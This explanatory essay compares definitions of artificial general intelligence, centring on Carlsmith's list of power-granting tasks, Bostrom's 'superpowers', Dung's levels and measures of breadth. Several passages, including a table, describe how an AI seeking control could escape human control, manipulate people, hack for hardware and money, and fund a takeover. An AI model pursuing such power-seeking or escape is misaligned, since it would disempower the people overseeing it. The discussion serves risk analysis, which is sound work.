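# Artificial general intelligence defined by breadth across science, engineering, strategy and persuasion

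## What people mean by artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes the common usage as a hypothetical system at or above human level "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks". Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have announced that they intend to build such a system. But there is no generally agreed definition, and people who use the term in forecasts, contracts and warnings often mean quite different systems.

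Artificial general intelligence is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which performs well only on one task or a small family of tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. Breadth, which many authors call generality, is the number of different kinds of task that a system does well, and is separate from how well it does each one. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate. A system can therefore become much better at what it already does without becoming more general.

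Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in virtually all domains. Authors differ on whether the comparison is with single people or with large groups. The researchers who first rallied around AGI expected superintelligence to come after it, but Musser reports that many people now use the two words for the same thing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University website, for example, equates AGI with an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive abilities of humans". The word "superintelligence" is also used more loosely now. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) describes a US executive order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", with the legal definition unchanged for now.

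### Where the term came from

One of the earliest definitions comes from Gubrud (1997). In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he argued that machines able to build goods molecule by molecule would set off an arms race between the major powers, and that advanced AI could create much the same danger even if those machines never worked. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where the work would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He did not require such systems to be conscious or to have any skill irrelevant to the job.

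Gubrud chose these tasks because he thought that people, more than materials or machinery, limited how much a country could produce and how hard it could fight. People tire, make mistakes, and sometimes resist being sent into senseless wars. A military and industrial system without people could go into action "without delay or resistance". His definition is based on what a state needs human minds for, which is why it differs so much from later ones.

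According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term "artificial general intelligence" became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had narrowed their field and wanted to return to its original aim of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone with more limited goals, some of which later helped advance the field.

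Early ambitions for AI included physical skill. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI then lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, so it no longer covered Gubrud's examples of a mine and an aircraft.

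### Four families of definition

Most current definitions compare machines with people across mental work in general. Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare this definition with those of Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's refers to "all tasks", which is far harder to satisfy because a persistent failure at one task disqualifies the system. None of these definitions specifies which human is meant. Fletcher and Khan point out that it could be the best performer at each task, a person picked at random or some average of everybody. Some forecasters specify experts, and refer to AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is one of the definitions that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) catalogued in *Artificial General Intelligence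 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* for RAND, a US policy research organisation.

A second family of definitions uses paid work instead of cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter, adopted in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet the condition about work but fail the one about autonomy, for instance if it wrote good software but needed a person to check every step. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which belongs with the cognitive definitions. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a more exact test of a related idea, "transformative AI". An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and the employer decides whether to hire it. AI counts as transformative once agents pass this test for half of all jobs,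 weighted by the money they involve. Other definitions drop the tasks and consider only effects, such as annual growth of 10% in the world economy.

Researchers who define general intelligence by learning give little weight to a long list of accomplishments. Fletcher and Khan quote Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity of a system "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". François Chollet emphasizes what Fletcher and Khan call "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how little preparation a system needs to become competent. He argues that developers can achieve high performance on almost any known task with enough data or tuning, so a high score may be weak evidence of how the system would handle something new. On this view, a system that has read the whole internet and passes every professional examination might still not be generally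 intelligent, while one that knows far less might qualify because it picks up unfamiliar work quickly.

The remaining family of definitions selects tasks by the power they give whoever performs them well, regardless of whether they are hard for machines or how many people earn a living from them. Gubrud's "industrial or military operations" is an early example. The best-known modern list is Joseph Carlsmith's, which covers domains such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. He wrote it to define "advanced capability", which he says explicitly does not require AGI, but others have since built AGI definitions from similar lists.

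### A researcher that cannot negotiate

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that outdoes the best human scientists at picking good problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Its owners then have it negotiate a licensing deal, and in its second message it reveals the lowest price they would accept.

The system fails Microsoft's definition because negotiating is a task and it cannot do it. It could still meet Google DeepMind's definition, since "most" allows some failures, but that depends on how well it does all the other things people do with their minds, such as teaching, translating and planning a budget.

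The system would probably fail OpenAI's charter definition, because research is a small part of paid work, while sales, purchasing, management and law all involve some bargaining. Yet its owners could earn enormous profits by hiring people to sell what it discovered, so it could meet an economic definition based on profit while failing one based on work.

Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to learn would judge a system that is good at science but bad at negotiation by how well it improves. Its initial failure would matter little if it became a decent negotiator after a few days of practice. But if it were still hopeless after studying a million recorded negotiations, its scientific skill would start to look like the product of heavy training in one area.

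An AI system that excels only at research might still give its owner power, in the form of materials, medicines or weapons that nobody else has. It qualifies as artificial general intelligence if excellence in one power-granting domain is enough, but not if a system has to excel in every domain on the list. A government worried about power might therefore pay the most attention to a system that many AI researchers would not call general.

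### What depends on the choice

Forecasts differ by decades depending on which milestone researchers are asked about. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. The median for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later, in 2116. Sarma and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap: firms must deploy the technology, not just possess it, to replace workers, and survey answers depend heavily on how the questions are framed. Both medians were later in the 2022 survey, at 2060 and 2164.

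Definitions of AGI can easily shift, even within a careful report. The RAND report first describes high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming humans at every task, but elsewhere as machines doing most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar. Language models did most of the drafting, under human direction and checking. The forecasting site Metaculus, by contrast, needs criteria that somebody can verify, but those it chose are easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI. In early 2026, its community forecast that AGI would arrive in about 2033.

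Sarma and colleagues suggest distinguishing when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. The timing of policy depends on which of these events a government is preparing for. In war games held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

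As Fletcher and Khan describe it, under Microsoft's investment agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would not benefit from any AGI that OpenAI produced, so someone had to decide what counted as AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports from December 2024 that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to count OpenAI as having achieved AGI only when it developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. This test was far from the public definition in OpenAI's charter, and it is less exact than it looks, because it is unclear which profits an AI system "generates" by itself. The partnership's terms also provided for independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Fletcher and Khan suspect that a threshold of this kind rewards delay and ambiguity, since declaring AGI changes who owns what even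 if the technology has not changed.

That clause no longer exists. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that lets Microsoft keep a licence to its models and products through 2032, but no longer an exclusive one. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states that the AGI clause is gone. In the same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new company principles that put less weight on AGI than the charter had, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observed.

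### Whether the term is worth keeping

Some critics would drop the term AGI altogether. They argue that nobody has settled what it means, that companies choose definitions that suit their business, and that this vagueness lets companies attract investment and public money for years without anyone being able to show that the promise has failed. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call the term a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that it helps technology companies avoid accountability, and they point to its influence on government, including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. When the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither specified a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims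 of AGI* (2026) noted.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that in AI research, a shared word creates an "illusion of consensus" that hides real disagreement about what AI is for. "Generality" has the same problem. They list eight things that machine-learning researchers have meant by it, including variety of tasks, variety of input data and success on data outside the training set. They don't think better definitions would solve the problem, because a single goal for the whole field would still crowd out other worthwhile goals, and the word's cultural weight would keep feeding hype however carefully scientists used it.

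Much of this criticism seems right, and the Microsoft contract supports it, since the two companies dropped the term when they wanted certainty. But the term is vaguer than some of its definitions. A system could clearly fail Mann's hiring test, for example, even though the test is hard to run. A company's commercial motive is a good reason to want outsiders to check its claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The charge of self-interest also doesn't fit the whole history. Gubrud was calling for arms control, and his definition described something he feared.

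Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue against AGI as a goal. Someone who agrees with them may still need a way to say which systems would be dangerous if built. Clearer terms would not end the dispute about those systems either. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations, still disagree substantially about timelines and risk even with the same data and definitions.

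The critics ask for specificity, and a list of named tasks with a stated level of performance partly provides it. The list is still open to their other complaint, that definitions of intelligence present value judgements as technical ones. Selecting tasks by the power they give means judging that power is what matters most about AI, and whoever draws up such a list has to defend that judgement openly.

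## The tasks that give power: where the list comes from and what it says

Joseph Carlsmith drew up his list of tasks while estimating how likely people are to lose control of AI systems that seek power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks the argument for this risk into six premises. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans to achieve objectives, understand the effects of gaining or losing power, and have "advanced capability", which Carlsmith defines using the list of tasks.

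### Carlsmith's definition, phrase by phrase

Carlsmith says a system has advanced capability if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that grant significant power in today's world when performed at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, strategy (business, military and political), hacking, and social persuasion or manipulation. The shorter list in his introduction omits hacking, which leaves four domains instead of five. He offers both lists only as examples, so the omission probably means little.

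A system that does research as well as an average professor would not meet the standard of "outperforms the best humans". But Carlsmith doesn't specify whether the best humans are individuals or teams, and the difference is large for most of these tasks, since nobody designs a jet engine or runs a national election campaign alone. He does add that the system should be able to automate the tasks almost fully. A chemistry model that proposes better molecules than any chemist would not meet this condition if people still had to choose the problem, run the experiments and notice when a result looks wrong.

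The phrase "some set of tasks" matters most for the question of breadth, because Carlsmith does not require the whole list or any particular number of items from it. A system that outperformed the best hackers but was useless at everything else would apparently qualify.

He uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives". Chess doesn't count, because winning at it helps with little else. The condition is about the task, not who benefits from it, so an AI system can have advanced capability even if its owner gains all the power or the system sits unused.

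Finally, a single system may "consist of many smaller systems interacting". A company could connect one model that finds flaws in software to another that writes persuasive messages and a third that plans campaigns. None of these models has to be general, as long as together they automate the task. An inspector who tested each model separately could easily miss what they do together.

### Why he did not write "AGI"

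Carlsmith wanted to identify systems whose power-seeking, if any, would be "worth taking seriously (in aggregate)" as a way nearly all humans could be disempowered. He thinks such systems can be less capable than the better-known milestones require, and he explains in footnotes what is wrong with each milestone.

He notes that "human-level AI" can mean a system that is in some generic sense as intelligent as a person, a system that can do whatever a given human can do, or a level of automation at which machines do almost everything better and more cheaply than workers. "Transformative AI" means AI that causes a change as large as the industrial revolution, which describes an effect, whereas he wants to describe the cause. "Superintelligence" is a stronger condition than he needs, and he finds it unclear what it means to compare AI with the whole of civilisation, since civilisation's abilities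 keep changing.

He objects most to the term "AGI". Some people use it for human-level AI, some for a humanlike ability to learn, and some for a particular way of building systems. He writes that it sometimes just means "the big AI thing". He also complains that the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI confuses learning a task with performing it. Advanced capability depends only on performance, so a system that already did research better than any scientist would qualify even if it could learn nothing new, while a brilliant learner that had not yet mastered anything would not.

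Carlsmith says his condition is closer to "necessary" for risk than to "sufficient". A condition is necessary if every dangerous system meets it, and sufficient if every system that meets it is dangerous. He accepts some false alarms and admits that certain systems with advanced capability might pose little threat, even in large numbers. He hasn't heard of a good threshold that is both, and he doubts that one exists.

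This looseness makes the opening premise of Carlsmith's argument easier to accept, and he puts the chance that suitable systems will be feasible before 2070 at about 65%. But the later premises, about how such systems would behave and how much damage they would do, then have to hold for the weaker systems too. He reminds readers to allow for this when they assign probabilities.

The condition may also not be strictly necessary. A million copies of a competent but unexceptional hacker, working day and night, might do more damage than any human expert could. Whether they "outperform the best humans" depends on whether one judges the quality of each attack or the total effect. Carlsmith allows for many interacting systems, which suggests judging the total effect, but he doesn't settle the point.

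For readers who want a more precise threshold, Carlsmith would favour the point at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a far higher bar, because it covers tasks that give nobody much power and adds a condition about price. It also describes what machines can do collectively, so no single system has to do everything. Carlsmith doesn't think AI has to reach this threshold to be dangerous. Even with a threshold this precise, experts' forecasts in a 2017 survey he cites varied with the wording of the question.

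### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a similar list seven years earlier. In chapter 6 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. Grace (2014) summarised them and their uses for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 8*. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's book in the same passage as his own list, but only for its definition of superintelligence.

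| Bostrom's superpower | What an AI seeking control would use it for | Nearest item on Carlsmith's list |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | None, though AI research is a kind of scientific research |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Business, military and political strategy |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do | Social persuasion and manipulation |
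| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Hacking (in the fuller list only) |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Scientific research and engineering |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on taking over | None, though business strategy covers part of it |

Four of the six have close counterparts on Carlsmith's list. He doesn't explain why the other two, intelligence amplification and economic productivity, are missing. He does say that he is less concerned than some writers with AI that repeatedly improves itself, which is the scenario where intelligence amplification matters most. The absence of economic productivity is harder to explain, because running a profitable business takes much more than strategy.

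The lists also differ in purpose. Bostrom imagined an AI with a plan to take over and considered which skills the plan would need. Carlsmith's tasks give power to whoever performs them well, including a company or government that owns the AI. His list is therefore useful to people who worry about who controls AI, even if they have no particular view on whether AI will seek power itself.

Bostrom sets a much higher threshold, counting an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Only one agent at a time can have a given superpower, because two agents can't each exceed everyone else put together. Carlsmith's condition, which hundreds of rival systems could meet at once, suits an argument about what AI systems might do in aggregate.

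Grace's summary also points out that an AI that is strong in a few areas may be able to produce the skills it lacks. One that is very good at AI research, for example, might build its own social skills. A list of separate skills tends to hide this possibility, and a system's gaps on either list may be temporary.

### Dung's ladder

In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung defined three levels of AI, the lowest of which uses a version of Carlsmith's condition. This level is powerful AI, or PAI, whose cognitive capacities make it superior to humans in some of the domains that grant significant power. AGI is superior to humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities, such as memory, planning and reasoning. Superintelligence is vastly superior to humans in all or virtually all of them, and Dung compares the gap to the one between humans and dogs.

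Every superintelligence is an AGI, and every AGI is a PAI, but an AGI need not be a superintelligence and a PAI need not be an AGI. For example, a system that surpasses people at military strategy and engineering but can't follow a joke is a PAI, though it may not be an AGI.

The step from AGI to PAI has a small gap, because Dung defines AGI by capacities but PAI by domains, and "virtually all" allows an exception. Suppose a system surpasses humans in every capacity except keeping a plan on track for months. It might count as an AGI and still fail at research, engineering and strategy, which all need long plans. This is unlikely to matter much in practice, but it shows that a list of mental abilities and a list of powerful tasks are not interchangeable.

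Dung's condition is also slightly easier to meet than Carlsmith's. It requires a system to outperform "humans" rather than "the best humans", and it doesn't mention automating whole tasks. Dung relies on his condition more heavily, since he holds that many kinds of PAI would be capable of disempowering humanity, while Carlsmith offers his mainly to avoid missing dangerous systems.

By the following year, the definitions of AGI and superintelligence had moved closer together. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe AGI as able to do every kind of intellectual work "much better than humans", and say that such systems may also be called superintelligence. They reserve a strict sense of superintelligence for systems that vastly exceed all humans. A reader who applies the definition of AGI from one of these texts to the argument in the other could easily misjudge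 how capable a system has to be.

### One domain or all of them

There are two simple ways to turn a list of domains into a test. A system passes the some-domain test if it beats the best humans in at least one domain on the list, and the every-domain test if it beats them in every domain.

Carlsmith's fuller list has five domains if the three kinds of strategy count as one. A system could excel in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 different combinations of at least one domain. Any of these is enough to pass the some-domain test, but only a system that excels in all five passes the every-domain test. A system that outdoes everyone at research, engineering, strategy and hacking but is second-best at persuasion fails the every-domain test, though it passes the some-domain test.

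Carlsmith's phrase "some set" fits the some-domain test, and so does Dung's PAI if "some domains" can mean just one. The clearest example is a milestone that Sarma and colleagues describe, which requires only that AI can do original science at expert level or above, from forming hypotheses to carrying out experiments, with no requirement for persuasion or strategy. They trace it to Holden Karnofsky's "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" of 2021.

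Other tests fall in between. A year before Carlsmith's report, Yampolskiy (2020) argued in *Human ≠ AGI* that AI need not be general to be dangerous, and that superiority in "a few strategic domains" is enough. He doesn't specify which domains or how many. If "a few" means at least three of Carlsmith's five, 16 of the 31 combinations pass, and if two are enough, 26 do.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) contains a more formal compromise, designed for games. A "superhuman AGI" beats humans in at least one game, loses to them in none, and never plays below the average human standard in the judgement of experts. If this rule were applied to Carlsmith's domains, the hacker that can do nothing else would not qualify, but a system that surpassed the best scientists and equalled the best people in the other domains would. That seems closer to what many people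 mean by general ability than either of the simple tests.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, though it acknowledges that the two are not identical. It redefines advanced capability as being able to perform "many important tasks at or above human level". This lowers the required performance from beating the best humans to equalling ordinary ones, but it also requires more breadth ("many" in place of "some") and drops the condition about power. A system that prepared tax returns, translated contracts and marked essays as well as a person could meet the new definition while falling far short of the old one.

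Adding a domain to the list makes more systems qualify under the some-domain test, because a system can qualify through the new domain alone, and fewer under the every-domain test, because a system has to meet one more requirement. Someone who wants to regulate cautiously would therefore want a long list with the some-domain test and a short one with the every-domain test.

The domains overlap. Political strategy involves persuading people, and hackers often get into a network by tricking an employee. Some of the 31 combinations may therefore never occur, and a system that became much better in one domain would probably improve in related domains.

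### How the list turns into a definition of AGI

Carlsmith's condition looks like a definition of AGI if the word "non-specialised" is added to it. AGI would then be AI that is not confined to one kind of task and that outperforms the best humans at research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. This definition combines Carlsmith's tasks with a requirement of breadth from definitions of AGI that have little to do with his report.

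Gubrud's 1997 definition already combined general knowledge with usefulness in almost any industrial or military operation. Two years before Carlsmith's report, *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) used the term AGI alongside a list that includes intelligence amplification, strategy, persuasion, surveillance and military dominance. The list resembles Bostrom's and appears in an account of how AGI might come to far exceed human abilities. It describes what AGI could do and does not set a condition for being AGI.

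The closest match among more recent definitions is in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI. It defines "full" AGI as a system that can autonomously do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, *Keep the Future Human* invites readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of, including chief executives, scientists, engineers, psychologists and political leaders, and to "wrap them all into one". Those professions cover most of Carlsmith's domains, but the imagined system must have all of their abilities, as well as those of writers.

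The composite definition is ambiguous in a way that neither of its sources is. "Non-specialised" could mean that the system must excel in every domain on the list, or that it need only be reasonably competent at many things and excel in one or two. A system that was a decent lawyer, teacher and programmer and also the best military strategist in the world would meet only the second definition. Anyone who uses the term has to say which they mean.

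### Why these tasks and not others

Carlsmith doesn't defend the items on his list one by one, but his account of power provides a way to test other tasks, by asking whether being extremely good at them would help many kinds of people or organisations with many kinds of goals.

Finance easily passes this test, since money helps with almost any goal. Bostrom's list included it as economic productivity. METR includes it among the work that AGI could automate, along with legal analysis, consulting, clinical diagnosis, marketing and the creative arts. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar have proposed a test based solely on making money. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reports that their "Modern Turing Test" requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months.

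Commenters on Grace's post disagreed about how much power a superhuman trader would have. One feared that an AI that gathered trillions of dollars would give its owners enough power to pursue dangerous projects, including more general AI. Another replied that people would close the stock markets and go back to signing paper on a trading floor before they tolerated such dominance. Financial power does last only as long as other people honour the trades, but they might not notice in time, or the trader might already have spent the money on something harder to take back. Finance therefore belongs on the list, unless "business strategy" is meant to include it.

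The case for law is weaker. A lawyer who won every winnable case would be extremely valuable, but judges would still decide the cases and legislatures could still change the rules. Most of the power of legal skill comes from persuading people who already have authority, which the list covers under persuasion and political strategy.

Logistics is harder to place on the list. Another commenter on the same post worried more about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate than about the trader, because it would know how to deal with the physical world. Armies and large companies depend on logistics, and it could count as part of strategy, but planning a campaign and getting fuel to the front take different skills. If the list names only "strategy", a tester might measure planning and overlook logistics.

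Manual work is the most contested omission. One defence of leaving it out is that an AI can get people to do it. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post from February 2025 or earlier, the pseudonymous author benwr points out that an AI that is bad at physically solving Rubik's Cubes can pay or persuade humans to solve them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly warns that a system that can't fold clothes or drive a car, and so doesn't count as AGI, may still be a national security concern. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect AGI to eventually use robots, but think it could meanwhile act through people or simple remote-controlled machines such as drones.

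Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object more generally to excluding physical tasks from definitions of AGI. They regard the exclusion as a value judgement that ranks the mental above the physical, with no technical justification, because physical tasks are no harder to specify. The argument about hiring answers part of this objection, because it gives a reason to leave out manual skill that doesn't depend on valuing it less.

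But that argument works only while there are people willing to do the work. Gubrud worried about war machines because soldiers and workers sometimes refuse. A government whose robots could replace its army and its miners would gain a kind of power that clever planning can't provide. Carlsmith's definition fits this case poorly because it covers tasks that give power when performed at an advanced level. Manual labour gives power through quantity, which a comparison with the best humans doesn't measure. One superb bricklayer has almost no power, but ten million ordinary robot bricklayers might give their owner a great deal.

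The skills that belong on the list depend on the kind of power being considered. In the same post, benwr proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The skills on benwr's list are predicting how people and organisations will behave, persuading them, delegating and building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over years. The list omits science, engineering and hacking, presumably because a good enough strategist could get others to provide them. But an AI that invents a new weapon gives its laboratory power even if the AI is hopeless at strategy, and only Carlsmith's list would cover that system.

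### When the tasks that give power change

Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise and that the set of tasks that give power "can shift dramatically" as society and technology change. Because his definition includes the words "in today's world", it refers to the world of 2021, unless each reader is supposed to substitute the present.

AI itself is likely to cause some of these shifts. A pocket calculator would have given a nineteenth-century bank or navy an advantage, but it no longer does because everyone has one. Hacking could change in a similar way. If defenders had AI as good as the attackers', a system that outclassed every human hacker might break into very little. It would still beat the best humans at a task that gave power in 2021, but it would give its owner little power.

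If the date is fixed, the definition is stable, and a developer could know in advance which systems would qualify. But over time, more of the listed skills would stop mattering, and new sources of power would be missing from the list. If the date moves with the present, the list stays relevant, but a system can start or stop qualifying even though it hasn't changed. That would be awkward in a law or a contract, but a moving date is probably right for forecasting danger, because the danger depends on the world the system is in.

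"The best humans" could also mean either people working unaided or people using the latest AI tools, and the gap between the two grows as the tools improve. In the discussion of benwr's post, a commenter pointed out that if AI makes human groups more capable, it also raises the standard an agent has to meet, so AI might never meet it, however powerful it became. The commenter suggested that keeping people ahead this way could even be a solution. benwr agreed that the standard would rise but doubted that it would stay out of reach, since AI systems could adopt most of the methods that make people more effective. The exceptions benwr gave were brain implants and genetically enhanced children.

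## What makes a system non-specialised, and how breadth is measured

"Non-specialised" can mean that a system performs many kinds of task, that it can learn many kinds of task, or that it is a single system rather than a collection of specialised ones. Writers rarely say which they mean, and a system can have one of these properties without the others.

### Performing many tasks

In 2023 the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI, because they could discuss a huge range of topics, work in several languages and handle more than text. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, agreed that generality was crucial but replied that it also needs a standard of performance, because a model that writes code and does mathematics but often makes mistakes is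 not yet general in a useful sense.

Breadth depends on the standard of performance used. A model might do a thousand tasks as well as an untrained person, two hundred as well as a typical professional, and three better than anyone alive. It is broad by the lowest standard and narrow by the highest, so a claim that a system is general means little without a stated level of performance.

### Learning many tasks

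Morris and colleagues quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who defined AGI as AI that is "not specialized to carry out specific tasks, but can learn" as broad a range of them as a human. On this reading, a system can be non-specialised before it can do any task well. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) illustrates the idea with chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

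Legg and Hutter also consider how quickly a system must learn. They ask whether a young child, who learns fast but can do little, is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that someone who solves a hard problem immediately may only be drawing on experience, and that someone with unlimited time may only need the patience to try every possibility. They conclude that intelligence lies in adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

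A training method can also be general even when each network it produces is a specialist. Engineers can train similar neural networks to play Go, recognise faces or write prose. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that many current systems learn only during training or from material in the current session. They think a robust system should also keep what it learns. A language model may master a new card game in one conversation and forget it by the next, whereas a new employee would usually remember it.

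### One system or many

The strongest challenge to the idea of a single system comes from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI could develop as a growing set of services, each built for a bounded job such as translating or designing circuits. One service would develop new services, so the set could eventually cover almost any task people wanted done. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". Together the services would do what people expect of a superintelligence, but none would have to be general or pursue its own aims across the whole set.

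Suppose a drug company buys a set of specialised software services. One proposes molecules, another plans the trials and a third writes the application to the regulator. If employees pass the results from each service to the next, the company is general but its software is still a collection of specialists. If another program passes the results along, chooses which service to call and orders a new one when none fits, it is hard to say what a single general system would have that this arrangement lacks.

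Several researchers at Google DeepMind are willing to count a collection as a single system. Morris and colleagues classify Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that distributes small jobs to human workers, as a general system that isn't AI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, allow that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, with its built-in tools and modules, both because outsiders often can't separate the parts and because the human brain has modules too. They accept the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone gives it better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

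For a definition based on power, a reasonable test is whether the collection can finish work that crosses several domains without people passing the work between its parts. The drug company's arrangement meets this test once the coordinating program is in place. Carlsmith's definition also supports counting such a collection, since it covers systems made of many smaller ones. A unified agent might still differ from Drexler's services in having one set of goals, but that is not a difference in capability.

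### A measure over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter tried to measure breadth without choosing a list of tasks at all. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Chess fits this pattern, and so does a game of guessing how many coins will land heads. Their formula is

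Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Σ sums the results over all environments of this kind that a computer could simulate. The sum, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

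The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Perfect performance in the 20-bit environment would add about as much to the total as a 0.1-percentage-point improvement in the 10-bit one.

The environments must be weighted, because there are infinitely many and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight to reward agents for preferring the simplest explanation that fits their experience. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

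Deep Blue scores very badly on this measure. It gets almost all the available reward at chess, but the measure gives chess a tiny weight because it is so complex, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that records which actions have brought reward, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The crude program ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments, which fits what people usually mean when they call Deep Blue narrow.

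But K, and therefore the measure, can only be approximated, because no program can find the shortest description in every case. The weights also have little to do with what people care about. Negotiating a treaty would count for practically nothing, because its description would have to include the other negotiators and would be enormous. Genewein and colleagues, who use the measure as theoretical background, suggest that anyone who finds the full set too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest", but someone would then have to choose those tasks.

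### Efficiency instead of accomplishment

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises François Chollet's objection to high scores as the point that a developer can increase a system's skill with training data. This objection led Chollet to propose, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. His measure takes into account the system's built-in knowledge, the amount of experience it needs and how far new situations differ from those it has seen.

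Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but Chollet would consider the first far more intelligent, provided its designers hadn't built in the winning strategy.

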